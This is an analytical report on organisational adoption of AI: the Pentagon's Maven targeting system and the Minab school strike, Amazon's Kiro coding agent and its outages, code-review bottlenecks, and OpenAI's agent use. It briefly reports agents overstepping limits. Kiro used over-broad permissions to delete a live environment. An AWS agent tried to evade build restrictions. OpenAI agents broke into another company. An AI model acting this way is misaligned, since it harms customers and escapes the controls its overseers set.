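Maven is mostly a decision aid, not an agent acting by itself. Palantir says that people select and approve the targets, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). Oversight consists of approving targets beforehand, and the speed comes from the steps around that approval. In March 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, demonstrated the sequence from detecting a target to acting on it. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reports that the time this takes has fallen from hours to minutes or less.

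The best-known measure of how many staff Maven saves comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which developed Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The corps used about 20 people to match the performance of the American targeting cell of 2003, which had more than 2,000 staff and which many consider the most efficient in the country's history.

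The corps achieved that hundredfold saving in exercises, whereas the earlier cell was fighting a war. The corps's 20 people also relied on outsiders. At least 21 companies supplied software, and developers revised it every 90 days, in time for the next exercise. Probasco thinks this cycle was a large part of the success, because soldiers could change their procedures while engineers changed the program. Most factory owners who bought electric motors had no such arrangement.

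Army leaders hoped that units using Maven would make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. One person making them all would have 3.6 seconds for each. Twenty people sharing the work equally would each have 72 seconds per decision, which is enough time to read a summary but hardly enough to question it.

### From experiment to standard equipment

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces used Maven heavily from the first day. Pentagon official James Mazol said about 50,000 people had used the system in January and over 100,000 by September (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* gives a lower figure of more than 20,000 active users in the spring, probably because it counts something different. According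 to Stanley, Maven helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days.

On 9 March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become a "program of record", with its own line in the defence budget, by the end of September. The Pentagon had already raised the ceiling of Palantir's contract from $480 million to nearly $1.3 billion.

In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026), Probasco says that Maven had no formalised training because the armed services do not really start work on training, doctrine and maintenance until a system has this status. Tom's Hardware dates Maven's use in real operations to the Kabul airlift of 2021, so doctrine was already about five years behind when Feinberg signed his memo. But Probasco believes that Maven would not have grown so fast under more structure,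 and worries that the new status could stifle the improvisation that made it popular.

Events followed the same order in the Marine Corps. An agreement of 1 October 2026 opened Maven to every Marine command, including the reserves. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reports that training materials were available but the plan for putting it to use would follow separately.

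### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 182. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late September, so most of what follows relies on anonymous officials.

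The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the American target database still listed it as a naval facility. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that nobody had connected this tool to the database. Analysts reviewed the building several more times in later years without correcting the entry.

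In late February the administration ordered an overwhelming assault, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials told the newspaper that the order left less time to settle the target list, and that the units responsible for protecting civilians, which had lost many of their staff, never reviewed the site.

The same officials described too much reliance on AI. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports their claim that some staff at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites three sources who told CNN that the Pentagon's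 target-development platform did contain alerts to re-check outdated intelligence, and that people passed over them for "expediency". The officials' and sources' accounts conflict unless the alerts appeared in a different program from the one staff were relying on.

This mistake could have happened without AI. The entry had been wrong for years, and officers working from a paper list in a slower campaign could also have struck the school. The analyst's remark, much like the radar log at Opana, failed to reach commanders because nobody had arranged a way to pass it on. In the final stage, haste took away reviewers' last chances to find the error, and faith in the software may have made further checks seem unnecessary.

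Psychologists call this faith *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine even against contrary evidence. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that because of this bias, putting a person in front of a system gives a false sense of security. An officer who approves a target in Maven judges the record on the screen. If that record wrongly describes a school as a naval base, reading it carefully will not reveal the error.

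After the strike, Palantir built tools that recheck old intelligence and flag what human reviewers may have missed, a source told Bloomberg. If CNN's sources are right, more alerts alone will not help much. The Citigroup trader also had alerts and overrode 711 of them. A hard block that kept a target off the list until someone confirmed it with recent images would be more likely to work. It would also delay many strikes on real military targets, and commanders in a hurry would press for exemptions.

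### The steps that stayed slow

Maven sped up one stretch of a longer process. The other steps still depend mostly on people.

| Step | Pace during 2026 |
|---|---|
| Finding a target and proposing a strike | Minutes or less, down from hours |
| Checking old intelligence | Done by people, and cut short before Minab |
| Legal and civilian-harm review | Done by people, with fewer staff than before 2025 |
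| Assessing damage | Analysts examine the results; Maven stores their reports |
| Agreeing with allies | Different rules in different countries |
| Replacing weapons and supplies | Supply chains not ready for months of war at this rate |
| Investigating a mistake | Months |

The Pentagon reduced its capacity for civilian-harm review while the number of proposed targets was rising. NPR (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut about 90% of an office that Congress had required for this work and dismissed many military lawyers. A US official told NPR that only one person at Central Command was still assigned to limiting civilian casualties.

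Suppose, for illustration, that a specialist needs 30 minutes to check one target for risks to civilians. Checking the first day's 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or about 42 people working 12-hour shifts. One person could check 24 a day. American forces struck about 342 targets a day over the whole 38 days, so that person would have covered 7% of them. Lawyers and intelligence analysts also check targets, so the other 93% may still have been checked. Staff can also check fixed sites long before a war, which would have been the right time to find the mistake at Minab.

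The investigation was slower still. Its findings reached Central Command in April. In a CNN report carried by KEYT, an official attributed the delay since then to the need to look further into failures that went back years. That may be a fair reason, but if other headquarters are waiting for the findings before changing their own procedures, they will have planned thousands of strikes in the meantime.

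Stanley himself named supply as a weakness. He said at a conference in September that the Pentagon had underestimated how long wars would last and was now preparing for fights of 90, 120 or 180 days. American planners had assumed the opposite of the French army in 1940, which expected a slow war and met a fast one. Better targeting only uses up the stock of weapons sooner.

### Use that runs ahead of doctrine

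The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks that the usual relation between technology and doctrine has reversed. During the Cold War, she argues, armed forces often had a working device for years before they made it central to their operations, as with early laser-guided bombs in Vietnam. AI now goes into combat within months, before anyone has settled the procedures for using it. In *AI on the Frontline*, Kreps (2025) identifies four ways this happens.

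- **Programmes from the top.** Senior leaders sponsor and pay for a system, as with Project Maven, which went from training its algorithms to live use in under a year.
- **Exercises.** Units try out tools in realistic but controlled conditions. Scarlet Dragon started in 2020 as a tabletop exercise in a headquarters basement, according to the Department of War, the Pentagon's new name for itself, and now takes place three times a year.
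- **"Shadow" use from below.** Soldiers adapt commercial or open tools without going through official channels. Ukrainian troops coordinated by Telegram, a messaging app, until their government banned it on official devices in September 2024 for fear that Russia could track them.
- **Updates in the middle of a war.** Developers change an approved system while units are fighting with it, as Ukraine did with Delta, its shared battlefield map.

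Each route to adoption advances one part of the work ahead of the others. Exercises give soldiers practice, but a tool that does well in them may fail when an enemy jams it. Shadow use can solve a local problem in a day, but commanders may not learn which tools are shaping their plans. A recent American case suggests that official platforms blur the distinction between these routes. Soldiers built VECTOR, a tool meant to help troops prepare for promotion boards, and the Army withdrew it for a compliance review, DefenseScoop reported. An Army official still praised it as the kind of innovation the service wanted.

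Kreps is most persuasive about allies. NATO officials at an air station in Sicily told her that member states use AI systems with different rules and different *confidence thresholds*, the level of confidence an answer must reach before people act on it. She imagines two allied teams that receive the same pictures. One fires on the system's recommendation while the other waits for a person to review it, so they miss the chance to act together. She proposes common thresholds, under which people could act at once on high-confidence identifications, review medium-confidence ones, and collect more information on the rest. This would put people's time where it is most useful, provided that the software's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. At Minab it might not have been, because software can report high confidence that a building is where the database puts it.

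The reversal is less new than Kreps suggests, since forces have used systems in ways doctrine did not yet cover before, particularly in wartime. Patriot crews used the automatic mode in 1991 against their original guidance, and training had still not caught up in 2003. Kreps herself cites the American cruiser *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people after misreading the output of a system that had worked as designed. AI may differ in that many units do this at once, because a software licence can reach a whole service in a day.

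Slow adoption also remains a problem. Stanley said that security approval for new software can take up to 18 months, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist whose Pentagon office rewrote the American policy on autonomous weapons in 2023, complains that officials hold back because they misunderstand the policy. In War on the Rocks' *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), he explains that it requires extra senior reviews for some weapons, but neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person in the loop for each use of force. Many people in the Pentagon had thought otherwise. The Pentagon can therefore underuse autonomous weapons while rushing its targeting software. It has since put the policy on a fixed schedule of revision for the first time, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

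### Headquarters built around agents

Maven mostly speeds up a headquarters without changing how it is organised. Benjamin Jensen and Matthew Strohmeyer of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, argue for reorganising it in *Rethinking the Napoleonic Staff* (2025). They point out that headquarters still divide their work among separate sections for intelligence, operations, supply and other functions, much as they did two centuries ago. The sections have grown, and each passes finished products to the next. They propose smaller staffs in which AI agents combine reports, update estimates and draft alternative plans, while officers frame the questions and judge the answers. A small headquarters would also be harder for an enemy to find and hit.

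They compared three designs for such a staff in scenarios of a Chinese campaign against Taiwan, including a blockade, a bombardment and a landing. They favoured what they call the adaptive staff, in which officers and agents revise a plan continuously as information arrives, instead of passing it from section to section. Scenarios can show which design looks most promising, but not how a small staff would cope after a week of little sleep, with its network jammed and an agent giving confident wrong answers. A large staff is slow partly because many people read the same plan, but some of those readers catch mistakes.

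The commander's capacity to review plans would also come under strain. Comparing every pair of plans takes three comparisons if the staff presents three plans, and 45 if it presents ten. Agents can draft the extra seven in minutes and may also rank all ten, but a commander who accepts the ranking has handed over part of the decision.

Richard Farnell, a US Army officer, argues in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute that people can see the same information without agreeing on what it means. Coalition forces moved fast in Iraq in 1991 because their leaders shared doctrine and an understanding of the problem, so units could act without constant coordination. Without that agreement, faster analysis lets people carry out incompatible decisions sooner. Farnell does not discuss the CSIS designs, but his argument is relevant to them.

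Farnell gives the example of an adversary that declares a three-day exclusion zone at sea near an important island chain. A staff could ask an AI system for the best course of action and receive a competent plan before anyone had decided which political aims were at stake or how much risk of escalation was acceptable. The system would fill these gaps with assumptions, perhaps those of a single service, and the other services would read the plan differently. He wants commanders to settle the aims first and use AI to expose where their staffs disagree.

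He offers no experiment, and the 1991 coalition had months to prepare, which a three-day crisis would not allow. Still, the admirals off Guadalcanal had a similar problem when they took ships into battle without a common plan, and better radar did not fix it. Jensen's smaller staff might agree more easily because it has fewer people, but that would not help the units and allies outside that staff.

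### Why Maven spread faster than new headquarters

Horowitz explained such differences in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) by arguing that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an organisation must change to use it. Aircraft carriers required a great deal of money and organisational change, so few navies ever ran them well. Expensive innovations that fit existing habits tend to favour rich states. Newcomers can benefit from cheap ones that require new habits, because established forces have more to undo.

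Maven required little money or organisational change. Its contract ceiling of nearly $1.3 billion over five years is small beside an American defence budget of about a trillion dollars a year. As Probasco describes it, the system let soldiers decide faster within accepted Army doctrine and workflow. The Army fitted it into its existing organisation, much as the Ponemah mill used a motor to turn its old shafts. Maven spread quickly, as Horowitz's theory predicts. The agent-based headquarters would cost little more in equipment but would abolish sections, posts and career paths, so the theory predicts a much slower start.

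His theory covers who adopts an innovation but not whether they can control it. An organisation can adopt a tool quickly because the tool requires no organisational change, then find that its existing reviews cannot keep up. War also affects adoption. Maven's users doubled after the fighting began, although its price and fit had changed little since January.

Beliefs about a race add to the pressure to move quickly. The Department of War (2026) called AI's transformation of warfare "a race" in its January AI strategy. A commander who believes this will count each month of delay as a loss and is likely to see a slow review mainly as an obstacle.

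### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command for drones, robots and AI. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, quoted in The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). According to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*, he also spoke of consequences for doctrine, organisation and the assumptions that have governed warfare for decades. In effect, he described a lag in doctrine and proposed to shorten it by changing the command structure.

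The American military services, such as the Army and the Navy, recruit, train and buy equipment, while 11 combatant commands direct operations. A four-star officer would lead the new command, which would have "service-like" powers so that one organisation could develop autonomous systems and prepare forces to use them. The Pentagon had already put its main bodies for uncrewed systems under one manager, whose office now leads the preparations. They are known as Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English archers defeated a larger French army.

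The command is still a plan. Its target date is 1 October 2027, which the project's leaders repeated in a letter of 19 October, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president can create the command, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and its special powers over budgets and buying may need a new law. A Senate committee has proposed a similar command with narrower buying powers.

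A day after the speech, the Army's acting secretary, Adam Telle, ordered the service to create its own command for autonomous systems, according to Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026). He also told staff to work out how these systems fit into at least six kinds of unit, from armour to supply, and to add specialist posts for drones and robotics. These orders deal with the slow work of reorganising people and their jobs, which factories often left until last when they adopted electricity.

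As announced, the changes to buying, staffing and testing would mainly reduce underuse. They don't settle who may approve an autonomous system's actions or how many such systems one person may supervise. Whether a force can control more of these systems depends on the answers to both questions.

In their October letter, the project's leaders promise not to "replace one bureaucracy with another". They want commanders in the Pacific and in Europe to choose their own mix of systems, much as Admiral Nimitz let each ship arrange its own information centre. Nimitz's ships also needed a common manual, and units that move between the two regions will probably need one too.

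## Amazon's software teams: AI-assisted changes and code review

Amazon, like the Pentagon with Maven, rolled out AI tools quickly and then had to work out how to check the results. It set a target for how many developers should use the tools, and by March 2026 it was contesting newspaper reports that the tools had contributed to outages. Amazon's account and the newspapers' conflict on several points, though less than they first seem to.

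### How a change reaches customers

Engineers at a large software company seldom edit a live system directly. A typical change passes through five steps.

1. An engineer, or an agent working for one, edits a copy of the code and submits the result as a *pull request*, a proposal to add the edit to the shared code.
2. Software tests the change automatically.
3. Another engineer reads it and approves it, asks for corrections or rejects it. This is *code review*.
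4. The author merges the approved change into the shared code, and further tests run.
5. The team releases it to *production*, the live system that customers use, often on a few servers first so that it can return to the old version if something breaks.

People normally have to approve the change at step 3, and some companies require another approval at step 5. But someone whose account has permission to alter production, or an agent using that account, can also alter it directly, for example to repair a fault at night.

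Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), said in December 2024 that engineers spend about one hour a day writing code, according to Fortune (2024). Testing, reviewing, releasing and fixing took up much of the rest. AWS was promoting an AI assistant for those other tasks, so it had a reason to stress them. If the figure is right, an engineer with an eight-hour day who could code instantly would finish the same work only 1.14 times as fast.

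Gains can be much larger when a tool handles most of a job. TechSpot's *Amazon engineers say AI has turned coding into an assembly line* reports chief executive Andy Jassy's claim that Amazon's assistant cut the average time to upgrade an application from 50 developer days to a few hours. Jassy also called for faster work so that competitors would not gain ground. Many engineers were spending less time on ideas and more on checking code that AI had written.

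### The 80% target and the December interruption

Amazon launched its coding agent, Kiro, in July 2025. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* says that the company's leaders set a goal of 80% weekly use and tracked adoption closely. Such a target can correct underuse, but it measures only whether engineers use the tool, not how they use it. An engineer can meet it by asking the agent for a test or by letting it act freely on a live system.

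In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro make changes to Cost Explorer, which shows customers their cloud spending. Employees told the Financial Times that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the set-up Cost Explorer ran on. That can be a reasonable way to clear a fault in a test system, but here it interrupted a live service in mainland China for 13 hours.

By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts, according to Particle.news' *AWS Rebuts Report That AI Agent Kiro Caused 13-Hour Outage*. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* reports that two people normally have to sign off its changes. But Kiro was working with its operator's permissions, which a human error had made wider than expected, so it could get round the sign-off rule.

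Amazon blamed the interruption on "user error", a misconfigured role that it said could have caused the same problem with any tool or with manual work. According to the company, the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and no customers had enquired about it. In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (2026), cloud-cost consultant Corey Quinn objects that "one of 39 regions" makes the outage sound smaller than it was, because the service was down for a whole separately run division of AWS.

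The two accounts of the December incident are compatible, because a person gave the agent too much access and the agent used it to delete a live service. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same access could have done the same damage, but most engineers would probably have hesitated first.

Afterwards Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access. This addresses the fault Amazon identified by checking who can reach the live system. The Financial Times also reported a second incident involving an AI tool. Amazon first said the second incident had not affected any customer-facing AWS service, then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Neither statement rules out an internal incident that customers never saw.

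### The retail outages of March 2026

In early March 2026 Amazon's shopping website and app failed for nearly six hours. Customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts, and more than 22,000 people reported problems to the tracking site Downdetector (Fortune, 2026). It was one of four severe incidents in a week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). Amazon blamed the long outage on a faulty software release.

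Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the retail site's infrastructure, asked engineers to attend a weekly meeting that was normally optional. The briefing note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", the engineers' term for what this report calls reach. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* says that the note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors and mentioned new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established". This amounts to an admission that doctrine still lagged eight months after Kiro's launch.

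Someone deleted the reference to AI from the document before the meeting. The Financial Times had seen both versions. Amazon published its denial on 11 March, the day after the meeting.

| Point | Press reports of internal documents | Amazon's public position |
|---|---|---|
| AI's part in the outages | AI-assisted changes were a factor in a run of incidents | One recent incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |
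| Sign-off | Junior and mid-level engineers need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes | No new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools |
| The meeting | A "deep dive" into what had gone wrong | A routine weekly review |
| Job cuts | Engineers blamed them for more urgent incidents each day | Cuts did not cause the increase in outages |

On the first point, Amazon and the briefing note were partly describing different things. The note covered several months, starting in the third quarter of 2025, while Amazon's response was about outages in a single week, so both could be right. "AI-assisted change" is also a broader category than "AI-written code". In the one incident that Amazon linked to AI, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an out-of-date internal wiki. That change could count as AI-assisted even if a person wrote all the code.

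Amazon insists that even this incident happened because its systems let one team's error spread too far, not because of AI. Out-of-date records had misled people at Minab too. Software that reads such records can repeat their errors to many people, often in a confident tone.

The deletion is harder to interpret, because somebody may have removed an embarrassing truth or corrected a draft that had blamed AI without enough evidence. Amazon has not said how many of the earlier incidents AI played a part in, which would help to settle this.

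The sign-off rule also remains in dispute. In one copy of the Financial Times article, engineers "will now require" a senior colleague's approval, and in another they "require" it. The second wording would fit a rule Amazon already had. Amazon says the newspaper corrected some of its first claims.

A broader measure is better documented. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* describes temporary rules for about 335 "Tier-1" systems, which directly affect shoppers. Treadwell called the rules "controlled friction", and according to NDTV they included two reviews and written documentation before a release. If these rules applied to every change to those systems, whether a person or AI wrote it, Amazon could introduce them and still truthfully deny a new rule for engineers who use AI.

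The 90-day reset would have ended around June. The March coverage was too early to show whether it reduced outages, and the results Amazon has announced since then cover how often teams release software, not how often those releases fail.

### Review as the slow step

Amazon's outages are a handful of disputed events at one company, but Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring engineering teams, has data on thousands of teams elsewhere. According to Dubach's summary of its 2025 findings, teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more changes, while review took 91% longer. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) draws on two years of data from 22,000 developers. Both reports compare high AI use with low use.

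| Measure | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 1,255 | 4,000 |
| Tasks completed | up 21% | up 34% |
| Size of a change | up 154% | up 51% |
| Time in review | up 91% | up 441.5% (median) |
| Bugs per developer | up 9% | up 54% |

With a 441.5% increase in review time, a change that used to spend one day in review would spend almost five and a half. Most of that is probably waiting, since Faros' *AI is making engineers faster. So why does everything feel slower?* also reports that the median wait for a first review rose by 156.6%. The firm describes reviewers as "buried". Changes have also become harder to read because they touch about 60% more files.

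According to the 2026 report, 31% more changes are merging without any review. This is a relative rise, so if 10% of changes skipped review before, about 13% would do so now. Over the same comparison, incidents per merged change more than tripled.

A vendor that sells measurement has an interest in finding problems to measure, and its customers may be firms that already suspected trouble. The data also can't separate the effects of AI from those of other changes during its adoption, such as job cuts, tighter deadlines or new kinds of work. The two reports cover different groups of teams, so the jump from 91% to 441.5% does not show that review became that much slower in a year. In *Agentic Code Review*, the engineer Addy Osmani answers part of these objections by pointing out that several organisations with competing interests have found the same pattern of more output and harder review.

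In the 2025 findings, individual teams merged nearly twice as many changes, but the DORA metrics, the standard measures of how quickly and reliably a whole organisation releases software, stayed flat. A manager who counted only merged changes would have missed that releases had barely changed.

### Developers' beliefs about their own speed

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, showed how wrong such impressions can be. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects, who listed tasks from their own backlogs, most of which would take an hour or two. METR then randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each of 246 tasks.

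Tasks took 19% longer with AI. Domenic, one of the participants, gives the margin of error as a slowdown of between 2% and 40%. Afterwards the developers thought that AI had made them about 20% faster. A manager who relied on their estimate would have scheduled eight days for work that takes ten without AI, and it would have taken nearly twelve.

That trial is now out of date, because it tested the tools of early 2025 on people who knew their projects extremely well, and agents have improved enormously since. METR tried to repeat it from August 2025 with 57 developers, but could not get a reliable result. In February METR (2026) explained that many developers had refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. These developers probably gain the most from AI, so leaving them out makes the measured gain too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which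 changed who applied, and it could not time the work accurately when developers ran several agents at once.

The raw results pointed to a speedup of 18% among ten developers who returned from the first trial and 4% among the 47 newcomers. Some posts then announced that METR had found an 18% boost, which *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) calls a misreading. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the same data and put the speedup at 6% overall and 12% for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. So developers had some idea of which tasks AI would help with, even though they had predicted its total effect poorly.

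METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. In a METR (2026) survey published in May, technical workers estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. They expected 2.5 times by March 2027. These are again beliefs, and they concern value rather than speed. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the first trial.

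Amazon also had trouble measuring AI use. An internal leaderboard ranked employees by how much they used AI, and some told 404 Media they had cheated to climb it. One did so after managers complained about the employee's low AI use. Amazon had said the rankings would not affect performance reviews, but several employees suspected managers looked at them anyway, according to Fortune (2026). The company closed the leaderboard in May 2026, saying it had served its purpose. heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?* reports that Amazon replaced it with a measure of how regularly developers use AI for meaningful code.

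New guidelines followed on 27 October. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop 'tokenmaxxing' to look productive* quotes them as calling AI use, the number of code changes and the number of reviews "deeply flawed" measures when detached from results. The guidelines say engineers should report when the tools don't help with their work, and managers should treat this as useful information. But they also tell managers to look at the tenth of staff who use AI least. *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)* (Neely, 2026) points out that an engineer who honestly reports that AI was no use may end up in the group that managers are watching.

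### Senior sign-off as a remedy

Many companies could adopt a sign-off rule like the one reported at Amazon, whether or not Amazon ever had it. It is an obvious response to the outages. Senior engineers know which parts of a system depend on each other and which shortcuts have failed before, and a junior engineer may not notice that an agent's tidy-looking change breaks a distantly connected system. Knight Capital's faulty installation went out without a second check.

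Amazon's own incidents make a mixed case for it.

- **The deleted environment in December.** Kiro already needed two approvals, and the wide permissions let it act without them. Another approval rule would have had the same gap. Narrower permissions would have closed it, and so would a preset limit that blocks the deletion of any live service.
- **The out-of-date wiki.** A senior engineer might have known that the advice was wrong, which is the best argument for sign-off. One who relied on the same wiki would have approved the change.
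- **The six-hour outage.** A second reader might have caught the faulty release. Releasing to a few servers first could have contained it even if every reader had missed it.

Sign-off also takes time that senior engineers may not have. The full-time reviewer in the earlier example could not keep up with 60 changes a day at twelve minutes each. A senior engineer who also designs systems and handles emergencies might have two hours a day for sign-off, enough for ten changes. Six such engineers could cover all 60. With only one, either the queue grows by 50 changes a day or each of the 60 changes gets two minutes.

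A senior engineer who spends two minutes on a change can read the description and confirm that the tests passed, but can't follow the logic of an edit across several files, so the sign-off is a formality. Requiring it may be worse than having no rule, because the author relaxes, believing that someone senior has checked the work, and the senior engineer assumes that the author did. Anthropic's paid testers, who missed most of the planted commands, had a similar task. A company can find out how cursory its own reviews have become by comparing the time each approval takes with the length of the change.

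Job cuts make this worse. Amazon eliminated about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025, mostly in middle management, and another 16,000 in January 2026. Quinn argues that mandatory review depends on the people the company has been laying off. The cuts covered many kinds of corporate work, so the loss of qualified reviewers was probably smaller than the totals suggest. Still, a company that counts on AI to reduce its staff cannot also use the hours it cuts for senior staff to check the AI's work.

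The review queue also delays good changes. An urgent security fix might wait behind fifty cosmetic edits unless the rule allows exceptions, and engineers under pressure will find reasons to claim them.

When agents write most of a company's code, almost every change is AI-assisted, so a rule that singles out AI-assisted work no longer separates risky changes from safe ones. While some engineers still work by hand, the rule also gives people a reason to hide their use of AI, which would conflict with a target for using it.

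Sorting changes by what they can damage avoids both problems, and Amazon's reset seems to have done this by covering only its most critical retail systems. If one in ten of the 60 daily changes touches such a system, giving each of those two twelve-minute reviews would take 144 minutes a day, or 72 minutes for each of two senior engineers. The other 54 changes would go through ordinary review and automated tests. Some harmful change will eventually come from a system that nobody thought critical, but the reviewers would have time to read the changes they approve.

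### Teams that rebuilt the process

Amazon engineers have also described teams that changed their whole process for building and releasing software. McLaren Stanley, a senior principal engineer on the company's shopping apps, said in June 2026 that production releases had risen 4.5 times on average in pilot projects across several teams, according to InfoCom's *McLaren Stanley (Amazon): Η AI δεν αντικαθιστά τους προγραμματιστές* (2026). In Computertrends' *McLaren Stanley (Amazon): AI programátory nenahrazuje, ale mění jejich roli*, he says that people naturally tend to build software as before and add AI here and there. He says teams that did this gained a certain percentage, while those that stopped to rethink their work sped up dramatically.

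The second group changed the steps around the coding. A designer, a product manager and an engineer now describe what they want to Kiro together, and a specification that once took weeks of drafts takes between 15 minutes and an hour. Because there is so much new code, the teams rely on automated tests that cover all of it and run whenever someone saves a change. When something breaks, an agent searches the logs for the cause.

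At an AWS conference in December 2026, another Amazon speaker, Martin Beeby, said that teams which changed their habits slowed down at first and later improved by a median of four times. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Coding Tools at AWS re:Invent, Including Bug-Finding Project C2* notes that he gave no further details of the study. The initial slowdown and later improvement resemble the productivity J-curve. The difference between these teams and the others resembles the difference between factories that rearranged their machines and factories that only replaced the engine.

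All of this evidence comes from a company that sells Kiro. The pilot teams may have been unusually keen or had easier work, and more releases are not necessarily better ones. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that a small AWS group called Velocity Labs took an open-source AI model from concept to public release in under a week. A new team with no old product to protect has fewer approvals to wait for.

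Better automated checks would help reviewers more than requiring another sign-off. In Amazon's Project C2, previewed at the same conference, an agent writes a formal description of what a program should do, looks for places where the code departs from it, and writes a test that demonstrates each bug. Amazon says Project C2 found nearly 800 reproducible bugs in 22 widely used open-source databases and storage systems. A reviewer can run such a test and see the failure, which takes far less time than searching for the bug.

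Tests of the code cannot show how much an agent costs or what else it does while working. AWS researchers described an experiment in which an agent trying to finish a build attempted to get round restrictions to obtain a software package. In August 2026, *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that Amazon had spent $1.8 million on a failed coding project using Anthropic's Claude, and that nobody had noticed for nearly five months. At an even rate of about $12,000 a day, a $100,000 spending cap would have stopped the project in the second week.

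## OpenAI's research staff: many agents, and days before an intrusion was noticed

The heaviest AI users among OpenAI's researchers deliberately use almost twice as much AI in a day as Amazon's failed coding project used without anyone noticing. OpenAI has published detailed figures on how its staff use agents. It has also had to explain why it took more than a week to notice that some of its agents had broken into another company.

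### How much the agents do

OpenAI measures agents' running time in agent-workdays of eight hours. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour by mid-August. Until June, people had worked more hours than agents. A Russian summary of OpenAI's November update, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, up from 0.5 earlier.

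The August figure divides by days worked, and the October figure by all days, including weekends. If researchers work five days in seven, 5.7 per calendar day is about 8 per day worked. Agent use would then have grown by a factor of about 2.6 in two months, not the 1.8 obtained by comparing the published figures directly. If researchers often work weekends, the true factor would be between the two.

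A load of 5.7 agent-workdays is about 46 hours of running time, or roughly two agents running day and night for every researcher. But use comes in bursts, and by mid-October more than a tenth of researchers had 16 or more agents running at once at their peak. In the September report, such counts included agents that other agents had started, so researchers can be responsible for agents they never launched.

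An agent can spend a whole night on a mistake, so running time is a poor measure of results. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* makes a similar point about the 3.1 figure, which measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) comes closer to measuring results. OpenAI estimates that in October agents finished, without help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian summary give more of the breakdown by type of work.

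| Type of work | Share that agents completed on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

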